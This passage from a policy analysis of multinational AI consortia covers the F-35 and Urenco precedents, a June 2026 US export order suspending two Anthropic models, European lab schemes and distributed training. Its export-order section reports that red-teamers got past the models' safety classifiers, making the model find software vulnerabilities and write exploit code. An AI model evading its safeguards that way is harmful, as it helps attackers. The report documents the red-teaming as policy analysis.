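At that point ten Turkish manufacturers were making more than 900 parts, including brackets, panels and engine components. Lord estimated that finding and setting up American replacements would cost $500–600 million (Defense One's *Ejecting Turkey from the F-35 Effort*, 2019), which is about 0.13 per cent of the programme's total acquisition cost of $428 billion. The United States paid the one-time engineering costs, so American firms got the work first (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lord*).

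GAO counted 1,005 F-35 parts made in Turkey, some of which had only one source. By December 2019 the programme had chosen a replacement supplier for every part, but about 15 parts still weren't being produced fast enough. Representatives of the main contractor said it would take more than a year to get new suppliers ready, partly because each had to pass tests showing that its parts matched the design.

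The Pentagon therefore stopped placing new orders in Turkey after March 2020 but planned to accept Turkish parts for aircraft due for delivery until 2022. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Lankford, American senators complained that the original plan had been to finish the phase-out by the end of 2019. Turkey lost its place in the programme about six weeks after the June warning, but its companies continued to supply parts for years.

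Turkey's removal also came at a bad time. The number of parts that reached the aircraft factory late had already risen from under 2,000 in August 2017 to more than 10,000 in July 2019. The removal didn't cause these delays, but GAO expected it to make them worse.

Seven years later, Turkey is trying to return to the programme. In July 2026, Donald Trump said that the United States would lift its sanctions and might sell Turkey F-35s (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he said Turkey had agreed to get rid of its S-400s. Turkey wants its original order of 100 aircraft on the original terms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*. But the State Department says American law still prohibits the sale while Turkey has the S-400s, and nobody has announced where the missiles will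 go (Newdick, 2026, *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*).

An AI consortium might find it easier to replace a member's computing time than a thousand aircraft parts. If suitable chips were available elsewhere, nobody would have to redesign and test a component. Removing the member's access would be harder. The United States could keep Turkey's jets in Texas and Arizona, but a consortium couldn't recover model weights that a former member had already copied.

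### Equal partners and a dominant one

The two projects shared their secrets very differently.

| | Urenco | F-35 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had access to the central designs | Cleared staff in three equal partner countries, and later at ETC | The United States and its main contractors |
| What others received | Working centrifuges for plants in the United States and France | Aircraft, and the drawings needed to make particular parts |
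| How secrets escaped | A subcontractor's employee copied designs | An intruder broke into a subcontractor's network |
| What the partners could do about an unreliable member | Veto new decisions, but not expel it | The United States could expel it and keep its aircraft |

Both leaks began at subcontractors, although the treaties and agreements dealt mostly with governments. Khan's leak did more damage, largely because he had access to the design of a complete centrifuge, while the Australian firm had information about parts of an aircraft.

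Urenco's equal partnership gave each government a veto over new transfers, but each also had to trust the other two to guard what they already shared. The United States avoided much of that risk by keeping the F-35's most valuable secrets to itself. Its partners then had to accept that another government could withhold software, spare parts or even aircraft they had paid for. Britain, the closest ally and largest foreign contributor, nearly refused those terms. Governments that want a joint AI project to avoid depending on the United States or China would have even more reason to refuse them.

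## The US export order on two AI models in June 2026

The F-35's partners accepted that the United States could withhold software they depended on. In June 2026 the US government similarly restricted access to two AI models when it ordered the American company Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to them without a licence, even inside the United States. It lifted the order 18 days later. This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A consortium with an American member would risk the same loss of access, because most of its engineers would probably be foreign.

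### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

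Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a *jailbreak*, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could access either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours.

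The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and two French politicians urged Europeans to back their own companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

On 26 June, a second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure, so its foreign partners still had to wait. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and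 Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### What each side said about the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak had made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

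Anthropic replied on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It added that recalling a model for such a narrow flaw would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company later reported that all eight other models it tested, some much less capable, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

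That comparison is strong evidence against the government's specific complaint, although Anthropic was testing its own product. More evidence supported the broader worry. On the day of the release, the head of red-teaming at Britain's AI Security Institute said his team had needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that extracted malicious answers.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards had justified a worldwide shutdown.

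Some observers suspected a political motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, after the company refused to give the armed forces unrestricted lawful use of its models. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the order, but a consortium would have to consider that its American member might come into conflict with its own government.

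### The letter and the law behind it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences to export goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Most controls are published rules that apply to every exporter. Lutnick instead used an *is-informed letter*, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Kessler said it also doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

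The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other applies when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used these powers to cover every foreign national, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had skipped the consultation and public notice that the first power requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

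The order applied to people inside the United States through the concept of a *deemed export*. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian, and one with a US green card doesn't count as foreign. Arms-export rules based on the same concept limited what the space station's engineers could tell one another.

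It is much less clear that using a model counts as a release, because the user gets answers without seeing the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that in 2016 BIS said potential access to technology was not a release, because it reveals nothing. BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026)). The bill suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

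The government could reply that access does give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train an imitation on the model's answers. The Harvard essay counters with an analogy to *object code*, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports.

A better argument for the government, which Rozenshtein (2026) discusses in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that the models' answers could themselves be controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But this would justify a ban on all foreign access only if the company's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

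The one lawsuit that challenged the order directly ended before a court ruled on these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models".

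### Chips, weights and access in late 2026

The United States once had a published rule on model weights. In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models weaker than the best open ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export closed weights without a licence, except to countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

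The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) established that the rule stayed legally in effect for at least another year while officials declined to enforce it, though many accounts treat it as having ended with the announcement. On 2 December, an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), reported that the department had formally repealed the rule. The repeal presumably also ended the control on weights, since the rule had created it.

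Chips are under much tighter control. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has three main parts that matter to a consortium, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

- Advanced chips need a licence if they go to any of three groups of countries that raise security, missile or arms-embargo concerns.
- They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient or user has its headquarters in the United States.
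- A data centre anywhere needs a licence for its chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

The third part lets BIS restrict remote access without calling it an export, because the licence applies to the chips and depends on who will use them. This approach has a stronger legal basis than the June letter, but it covers only access to chips and wouldn't apply to a foreigner who asks a model questions.

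Sales to China itself are still possible in principle. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case (Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). Congress is close to tightening the rules. In early December, its leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence bill three bills that would ban sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, limit Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad and require the tracking of exported chips (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

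An executive order of 2 June 2026 sets the current framework for new models. It asks developers to voluntarily show their models to the government up to 30 days before release. So as of December 2026, no published rule appears to stop foreigners from using an American frontier model, but the Commerce Department claims the power to stop them by letter and has used it once.

### Ten nationalities and one training run

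In this invented case, an American company trains a model for a consortium at its data centre in Virginia. Germany and Singapore each contribute a data centre, with chips from an American supplier. The team in Virginia has 100 engineers, ten each from the United States, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan and Singapore. None of the 90 foreign engineers has a green card.

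| Transfer | Could it need a licence? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to Germany | Normally no, unless the centre also serves Chinese companies on a significant scale | Commerce |
| Chips to Singapore | Yes, if Singapore owns and uses the centre | Commerce, with State, Defense and Energy reviewing the application |
| Weights copied to Germany, or opened to foreign engineers in Virginia | Probably only after a new letter or rule | Commerce, or the American company |
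| Unpublished source code | Probably only after a new letter or rule | Commerce, or the American company |
| Technical advice to staff in Singapore | Possibly, if it concerns the controlled chips | Commerce |
| Use of the finished model | Only after a new letter, which a court might overturn | Commerce, or the American company |

Oddly, contributing in kind can make the chips harder to get. The American company could probably receive them without a licence if it owned and used the data centre in Singapore, but Singapore needs American permission if it builds the same centre as its own contribution.

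Buying chips made outside the United States might not help, because American law also covers some foreign goods made with American technology. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over products made in Germany for the Chinese company Huawei, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Rozenshtein calls the model's weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Sending a copy to Germany would be an export, and letting an Indian engineer work on them in Virginia would probably be a deemed export. Neither seems to need a licence at present, since an export needs one only where a rule or a letter from the government requires it. But the government could send such a letter at any time.

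Showing a French engineer in Virginia a program's unpublished source code is a deemed export. Giving the same engineer the object code is not, but object code would be little use to someone whose job is to improve the program. Advice is even harder to separate from ordinary work. If Commerce ever listed the model as a controlled item, a conversation about which training settings to try could count as information necessary to develop it.

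If the consortium received a letter like Anthropic's, 90 of the 100 engineers would lose access that evening. The central organisation would also count as foreign if its members had set it up in a country such as Switzerland. The ten Americans would then have to find every coding tool and automated agent that passed their colleagues' requests to the model, since Greenberg Traurig's lawyers warn that indirect use can also be a deemed export. They might reasonably switch everything off, as Anthropic did.

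### What a treaty exemption would need

The governments could try to remove this risk in the consortium's founding treaty. The ITER and space station agreements are poor models because they leave each member's export laws in force. The nearest American precedent is the letter of 26 June, which exempted named organisations and their foreign employees. That solved the problem of nationality, but one official can change the exemption at any time, so a government could not rely on it when planning a data centre.

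A useful exemption would have to cover everything in the table, including transfers between members after the first export. Otherwise Germany might receive the weights legally and still need American permission to show them to a Japanese engineer. The exemption would also have to cover people according to their role and security clearance, so that hiring someone from an eleventh country didn't require a new treaty. Urenco's later treaty has a similar procedure for outsiders. The other members would need to make the same promises about their own export laws.

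In return, the United States would presumably want a ban on passing anything to outsiders and security rules at every site that held the weights, like those the diffusion rule would have required for American models stored abroad. A treaty promise alone might not bind the Commerce Department, so Congress would probably have to write the exemption into the Export Control Reform Act.

The emergency clause would be the hardest to negotiate. No American government is likely to give up the power to stop a model it considers dangerous, and other members might want the same power. The members could require any such order to include written reasons, undergo technical review by experts from several members, and expire after a fixed number of days. They should also let engineers repairing the model keep their access, whatever their nationality. Anthropic's foreign staff had to wait two weeks for permission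 to use the model whose safeguards the company was trying to fix.

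## Multinational AI laboratories launched and proposed since 2025

The June order gave European governments another reason to want their own AI laboratory. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched such a laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The governments' in-kind contribution will be computing time, and companies will contribute most of the money.

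Other proposals range from a shared model assembled by volunteers to a $500 billion project with its own fleet of chips. They differ in what members would contribute and who would be in charge, but they differ most in size.

### What EFAI's members contribute

Private partners have committed €800 million to the EFAI laboratory over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). That is €160 million a year. Some of it may not be cash. DYD's *AMD w projekcie EFAI z udziałem Polski* (2026) describes the more than €800 million as covering both budget and technology contributions. The American chipmaker AMD is a founding industrial partner.

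The public share is 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, the governments' in-kind contribution would be worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion over five years, which is more than everything the companies had promised.

This makes the headline budget hard to interpret. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives initial funding of over €1 billion and expects the laboratory to start work in the second quarter of 2027. If that figure includes the €800 million, the remaining €200 million or so would pay for only one year of computing at €2 an hour. Either the founders have used a much lower price or the total leaves out most of the computing time. ITER's members avoided this confusion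 by agreeing on a credited value for each part.

Early coverage of EFAI was clearer about its funding than about its legal form, its voting rules or whether it will publish its models' weights. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS. But advisers don't usually decide what happens when a government delivers less computing time than it promised.

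Reports also call the laboratory open and non-profit, but a non-profit organisation can keep its models secret, and an open laboratory might publish its papers but not its weights. If EFAI publishes everything, it can manage with rules as simple as CERN's. Otherwise, seven governments and several companies will need to agree on who may use each model, and AMD will presumably want to know whether its competitors will be among them.

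### How far 100 million GPU-hours would go

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours equals about 11,400 processors running continuously for a year. Processors sometimes fail or sit idle. If they were busy 80 per cent of the time, EFAI would need about 14,300.

Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in July 2024. With similar chips, EFAI could do three such training runs a year if it did nothing else. A year's GPU-hours would total about 1.2 × 10²⁶ computing operations, just above the threshold for the most powerful models in the American diffusion rule of January 2025. Newer chips would do more per hour, but leading companies have those too.

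A laboratory can't spend its whole allowance on final training runs, because researchers need to try out ideas first. EFAI could instead run a respectable research programme of a hundred experiments, each using a million GPU-hours. This seems closer to what the founders have in mind. Telecompaper describes a laboratory for frontier models, but Le Fil IA describes research on untried designs such as world models, which learn how the physical world behaves. An earlier plan with a similar name included world models, agents and AI for physical machines among its early priorities (MLex, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*).

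### Europe's other projects

EFAI is one of several European schemes, and it is easy to mix them up.

| Scheme | Purpose | Who supplies what |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Research on new kinds of AI | Governments supply computing time, companies supply money and technology |
| AI gigafactories | Large data centres for many users | Companies build and run them with public support |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | One large open-weight model | The EU supplies supercomputer time, a company leads the work |
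| ELAI | A virtual institute for AI research | Research centres in 17 countries take part |

The EU's AI gigafactories are by far the largest of these projects. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven, to be funded by up to €10 billion of EU and national money and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to era.gv.at's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Start-ups, universities and public authorities would be able to use them. The Good Lobby puts the number of sites at five and says each would have more than 100,000 advanced processors.

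Governments can support a gigafactory by promising to be its customer. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa buduje potęgę AI. Polska chce inwestycji wartej ponad 10 mld zł* (2026) reports that in July Poland's government guaranteed that it would buy about €100 million of a future site's computing power. This is about 4 per cent of the expected investment, but a guaranteed customer makes it easier for the private consortium to borrow the rest. At €2 per GPU-hour, Poland would get 50 million GPU-hours, half of EFAI's yearly allowance. A government could in principle give the hours it bought to a joint laboratory as an in-kind contribution.

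EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, also uses a very different selection process from ITER's, in which governments bargained over who would make each part. It told governments to commit before the call opened and not to discuss future bids with particular consortia. Bidders then compete, which should favour good sites over politically convenient ones, but a country can promise support and get nothing built on its territory.

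Bidding was due to close on 12 November, with decisions expected in early 2027. The day after the deadline, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the gigafactory plan as stalling. Private projects have moved ahead, including a planned site for 100,000 processors at Narvik in Norway.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge is a competition rather than a pooling arrangement. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced in February that it would fund a single project to train a frontier model. The winner gets time on Europe's public supercomputers, and a private company has to lead the team, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. One company can make decisions much faster than a committee of governments. The model must have open weights and at least 400 billion parameters.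 The largest Llama 3.1 model already had 405 billion in 2024, so a model could meet the size requirement and still be well behind the frontier.

ELAI is the most widely spread of the four schemes. In November it won the Commission's competition for a pilot institute under RAISE, the initiative whose lack of focus had worried the Centre for Future Generations. Sankowski's institute, IDEAS, is the only Polish partner, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). Europe may struggle to find enough researchers to staff a second laboratory.

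### Project Tapestry and the price of a dataset

Project Tapestry is closer than EFAI to a consortium that runs entirely on in-kind contributions. It is a project of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that IBM and Meta launched in 2023. Institutions would contribute data, computing power and expertise to a shared *base model*, a general model that each could adapt to its own language or field.

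The members would have to decide how much each contribution was worth, at least if they wanted to tie votes or privileges to it. Computing time is easy to value because it has a market price. Data is harder to value, but one method is to train a small model with and without a member's dataset and compare the results.

Suppose two national libraries contribute largely the same books. A test model scores 50 without either collection, 60 with either one and 60 with both. Removing one library's books while keeping the other's doesn't change the score, so measuring credit by removal would give both libraries zero, even though their books raised the score by 10 points. A fairer method is to average what each library adds over every order in which the two could have joined. Each adds 10 points if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so each gets 5. Economists call this average the *Shapley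 value*.

Testing every combination of two members' collections takes four models, including one that uses neither. With 20 members it would take more than a million, so a real project would have to estimate each collection's value from a sample of combinations. That value could also depend on the test, because a collection of Finnish legal texts does little for a mathematics score. Urenco's founders had a similar problem with centrifuge designs and left it to three evaluators. An AI consortium would probably also rely on a panel's judgement, with some measurements for the panel to consider.

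### Plans for a larger laboratory

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a November 2025 paper from an Oxford-led group, makes a broader case for pooling resources. It is aimed at countries other than the United States and China, few of which could afford to develop advanced AI alone.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has the better-known plan for Europe. The proposed budget is €35 billion over three years, or nearly €12 billion a year, more than 70 times what EFAI's private partners have promised annually. The laboratory would hire leading researchers and let them decide much of their own work. This is close to how CERN runs its accelerators, and it gives governments less room to insist on making particular parts.

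In a separate analysis of the EU's plans for a frontier AI initiative, CFG favours bringing in outside partners with funding, computing power, data and expertise, and suggests Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also accepts the EU's aim of handing over successful ventures once "private capital can take over".

The handover would need careful rules. If Canada contributed 20 million GPU-hours to a method that a new French company then sold, Canada would have helped create a foreign competitor to its own firms, unless it received shares in the company or a licence to use the method. ITER's treaty deals with this by guaranteeing licences to members, but private investors may not want to buy into a company whose main asset seven or ten governments can already use.

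### A $500 billion project run like a company

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has set out a project that would cost about $500 billion and have about 3 million chips, or roughly $167,000 per chip including buildings, power and everything else. If ten countries split the cost equally, each would pay $50 billion, well above the €25.8 billion that auditors expect the whole EU to spend on ITER.

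| | Processors | GPU-hours a year | Time needed to supply EFAI's yearly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | equivalent of 11,400 | 100 million | 1 year |
| One gigafactory | 100,000 | 876 million | 6 weeks |
| Seven gigafactories | 700,000 | 6.1 billion | 6 days |
| Leicht's project | 3 million | 26.3 billion | 33 hours |

The table treats all processors as equally fast and always running. Leicht's 3 million chips would presumably be newer than many in public supercomputers, so the real gap is probably wider.

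Managers would run Leicht's project like a company, which is a sensible response to the divided authority that slowed ITER. But they could do this only if they controlled most of the budget. A chief executive who depends on Japan for a data centre and on Germany for the electricity can't cancel either one if plans change. Company-style management therefore works best with cash contributions, which governments find hardest to justify at home. Members could compromise by supplying sites and power in kind while paying cash for staff and imported chips.

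### Intelsat and votes in proportion to money

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, have suggested Intelsat as a model for an international project to build human-level AI. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Its structure gave the United States most of the power while still giving the other members a real stake.

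Members owned the satellites jointly and paid for them in cash, in proportion to their shares. Each country built and owned the ground stations on its own territory. The division was neat because a single manager ran the shared part and the national parts only had to meet a technical standard. A member whose ground station was late had no service, but it did not delay the satellites.

Members voted in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the American company that held the US share and managed the system, started with about 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points more, or about 73.5 per cent at the start. The United States could block any decision but couldn't make important ones alone. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped any one member's vote on the governing board at 40 per cent.

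Intelsat also had a mild version of fair return. When bids were comparable in quality, price and timing, managers were supposed to spread contracts among members roughly in proportion to their shares. A country's industry could therefore win work only if it was competitive, which made the rule much cheaper than ITER's.

The first satellite was in orbit less than eight months after the founding agreement. That was much faster than the other cases, but Comsat had ordered the satellite before the agreement existed. An AI project could start just as quickly if an American company brought a working laboratory, but probably not otherwise.

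Some of Intelsat's members came to resent depending on its leader, the United States. When France and West Germany built their own communications satellites, called Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch them only if they didn't compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane. A country that joined an American-led AI project might likewise have to limit or give up its own national project.

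The comparison is also weaker technically, because the owner of a ground station can receive a satellite's signals without having a copy of the satellite, whereas a national data centre running the shared model would ordinarily hold its weights.

### Is a smaller project worth doing?

The case for a project as large as Leicht's is that a model slightly behind the frontier may be worth very little. If companies can buy a better model from an American supplier, few will choose the consortium's. Without customers, the consortium earns no revenue to pay for its next model, which then falls further behind. Governments would also gain little bargaining power from a model that nobody preferred to use. On this view, spending €1 billion over five years is worse than spending nothing, because it lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem.

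CFG proposes a different use for a smaller laboratory. It argues that a publicly supported project can explore "novel research paradigms" that profit-seeking companies have less incentive to try, and can escape the pressure to "release or perish". The Transformer is a good precedent, since it needed no more computing power than researchers already had. EFAI's hundred experiments a year might produce something comparable.

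However, a discovery wouldn't necessarily put its discoverers ahead. If EFAI published a better design, an American company with a hundred times as many chips could test it at full scale within months. EFAI could keep the design secret, but then it would no longer be open, and it would still need far more chips to use the design fully. Europe would keep the researchers who understood the method best unless another employer hired them away. The prospect of new methods is therefore a strong reason to fund research, but a weaker reason to expect a small consortium to catch up.

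A consortium could also train a model a year or so behind the best, letting the leading companies pay for the failed experiments and adopting the methods that worked. Members would value the model mainly as insurance against losing access to better ones. The British hospitals and companies that lost access to Anthropic's models in June would have benefited from an older model that the US government could not switch off.

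Anyone can already download an open-weight model for free, so a follower would have to offer something more, such as guaranteed updates, good performance in smaller languages or training data that members could inspect. It would also be a safeguard if today's open-weight developers stopped releasing models. But governments should probably compare its cost with that of keeping downloaded models on their own computers, which would provide much of the same protection.

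Leicht's threshold is therefore most convincing if members want to compete with American companies for customers or influence. A consortium that wants a reliable fallback needs an adequate model under its own control, which doesn't require 3 million chips. EFAI has the resources for research and perhaps for a modest fallback. To challenge the leading companies, it would need many times its current computing time. Europe's gigafactories might supply that time, but they don't exist yet.

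## How a training run could be divided and what a late member would cost

Governments that lend computers to a joint project will usually want to keep them at home. A consortium that trains a single model would then have to link data centres in several countries. The largest companies have a similar problem because the biggest clusters are outgrowing single data centres, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

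Engineers can give each site a full copy of the model or only some of the model's layers. This choice largely determines whether a late member slows the run slightly or stops it.

### Full copies and separate layers

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer performs a calculation and passes the result to the next, and the last layer produces a prediction. A course on large-scale computing from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) lists several ways to divide training. Some, such as splitting the calculations within a layer, need such fast connections that they should stay inside one machine. Over long distances, it is more practical to give each site a full copy of the model or different layers of it.

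If seven countries each hold a full copy, an arrangement engineers call *data parallelism*, training works like this:

1. Every site loads the same weights and a different share of the training text.
2. Each site runs a batch of its text through its copy and calculates how to adjust the weights.
3. The sites send one another their adjustments and average them.
4. Every site applies the average, so all seven copies are identical again.

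The sites repeat the last three steps until the text runs out. In 2023, Google researchers published a variant called DiLoCo, in which each site makes many adjustments to its own copy before the sites exchange and combine their total changes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the researchers made up to 500 adjustments between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

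If the seven countries instead divide a 70-layer model into blocks of ten layers, an arrangement called *pipeline parallelism*, it works like this:

1. The first country runs a small piece of text through its ten layers, sends the results to the second country and starts on the next piece.
2. Each country does the same in turn, until the seventh produces a prediction and measures the error.
3. Corrections travel back through the countries in reverse order, and each country adjusts its own layers.

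### What the sites have to send each other

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, produces 2 terabytes of adjustments, or 16,000 gigabits. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second takes 160 seconds to send them. The table assumes that a training step takes 10 seconds and that the sites stop computing while they exchange adjustments.

| Sites exchange after | Computing time | Sending time | Added to the run |
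|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 10 seconds | 160 seconds | 1,600% |
| 100 steps | 1,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 16% |
| 500 steps | 5,000 seconds | 160 seconds | 3% |

If the sites exchanged adjustments after every step, the run would take 17 times as long, which would make it impractical. Exchanging every 500 steps adds little time. The sites can reduce the delay further by rounding each adjustment to 4 bits, which cuts each exchange from 160 seconds to 40, or by continuing to compute while they send.

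A rich consortium could also buy a faster connection. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 American sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. After each training step, the sites could exchange updates for a 72-trillion-parameter model in about a fifth of a second. Epoch AI estimates that connecting the sites would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

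Dividing a training run across an ocean would be harder but not impossible. The sites would need a connection of 32 terabits a second to exchange a trillion-parameter model's adjustments in half a second. That is about a sixth of the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

Countries that split the layers have to send intermediate results instead of adjustments. Suppose the model uses 8,192 two-byte numbers for each *token*, a word or part of a word, and processes 10 million tokens in each step. Each country must send its neighbour 164 gigabytes per step, which takes 13 seconds at 100 gigabits a second. This is longer than the step, and the countries can't save the results for 500 steps because the next country needs them to do its work.

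Compression also helps with a layer split. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis Research shrank the results sent between sites by up to a hundredfold and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. Larger models also need to send less data relative to their computing, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data but quadruples the computing. The main advantage of a layer split is that each site needs less memory, which matters to volunteers with home computers, but a government data centre can easily hold a full copy of the model.

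Meta has used both methods. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs on 100,000 processors in several buildings. Meta put full copies of the model in different buildings and split the layers over shorter distances, because any traffic between layers that doesn't overlap with computation adds to the training time.

Meta's researchers found an exception for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Such a model can have many weights to exchange without producing larger intermediate results, so splitting its layers between buildings can be faster than giving each building a full copy. But Meta considered only methods that leave the results of training unchanged, which rules out long gaps between exchanges. A consortium willing to exchange only every few hundred steps would probably still do better with full copies.

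### How well distant sites have trained models

The table lists three of the largest training runs across distant sites in 2025 and 2026, all of which used full copies of the model. The details come from NVIDIA, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) and *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | Two data centres about 1,000 km apart | Over 96% of single-site speed |
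| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time, over the internet | Roughly as good as Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023 |
| A Google model | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods on the same links |

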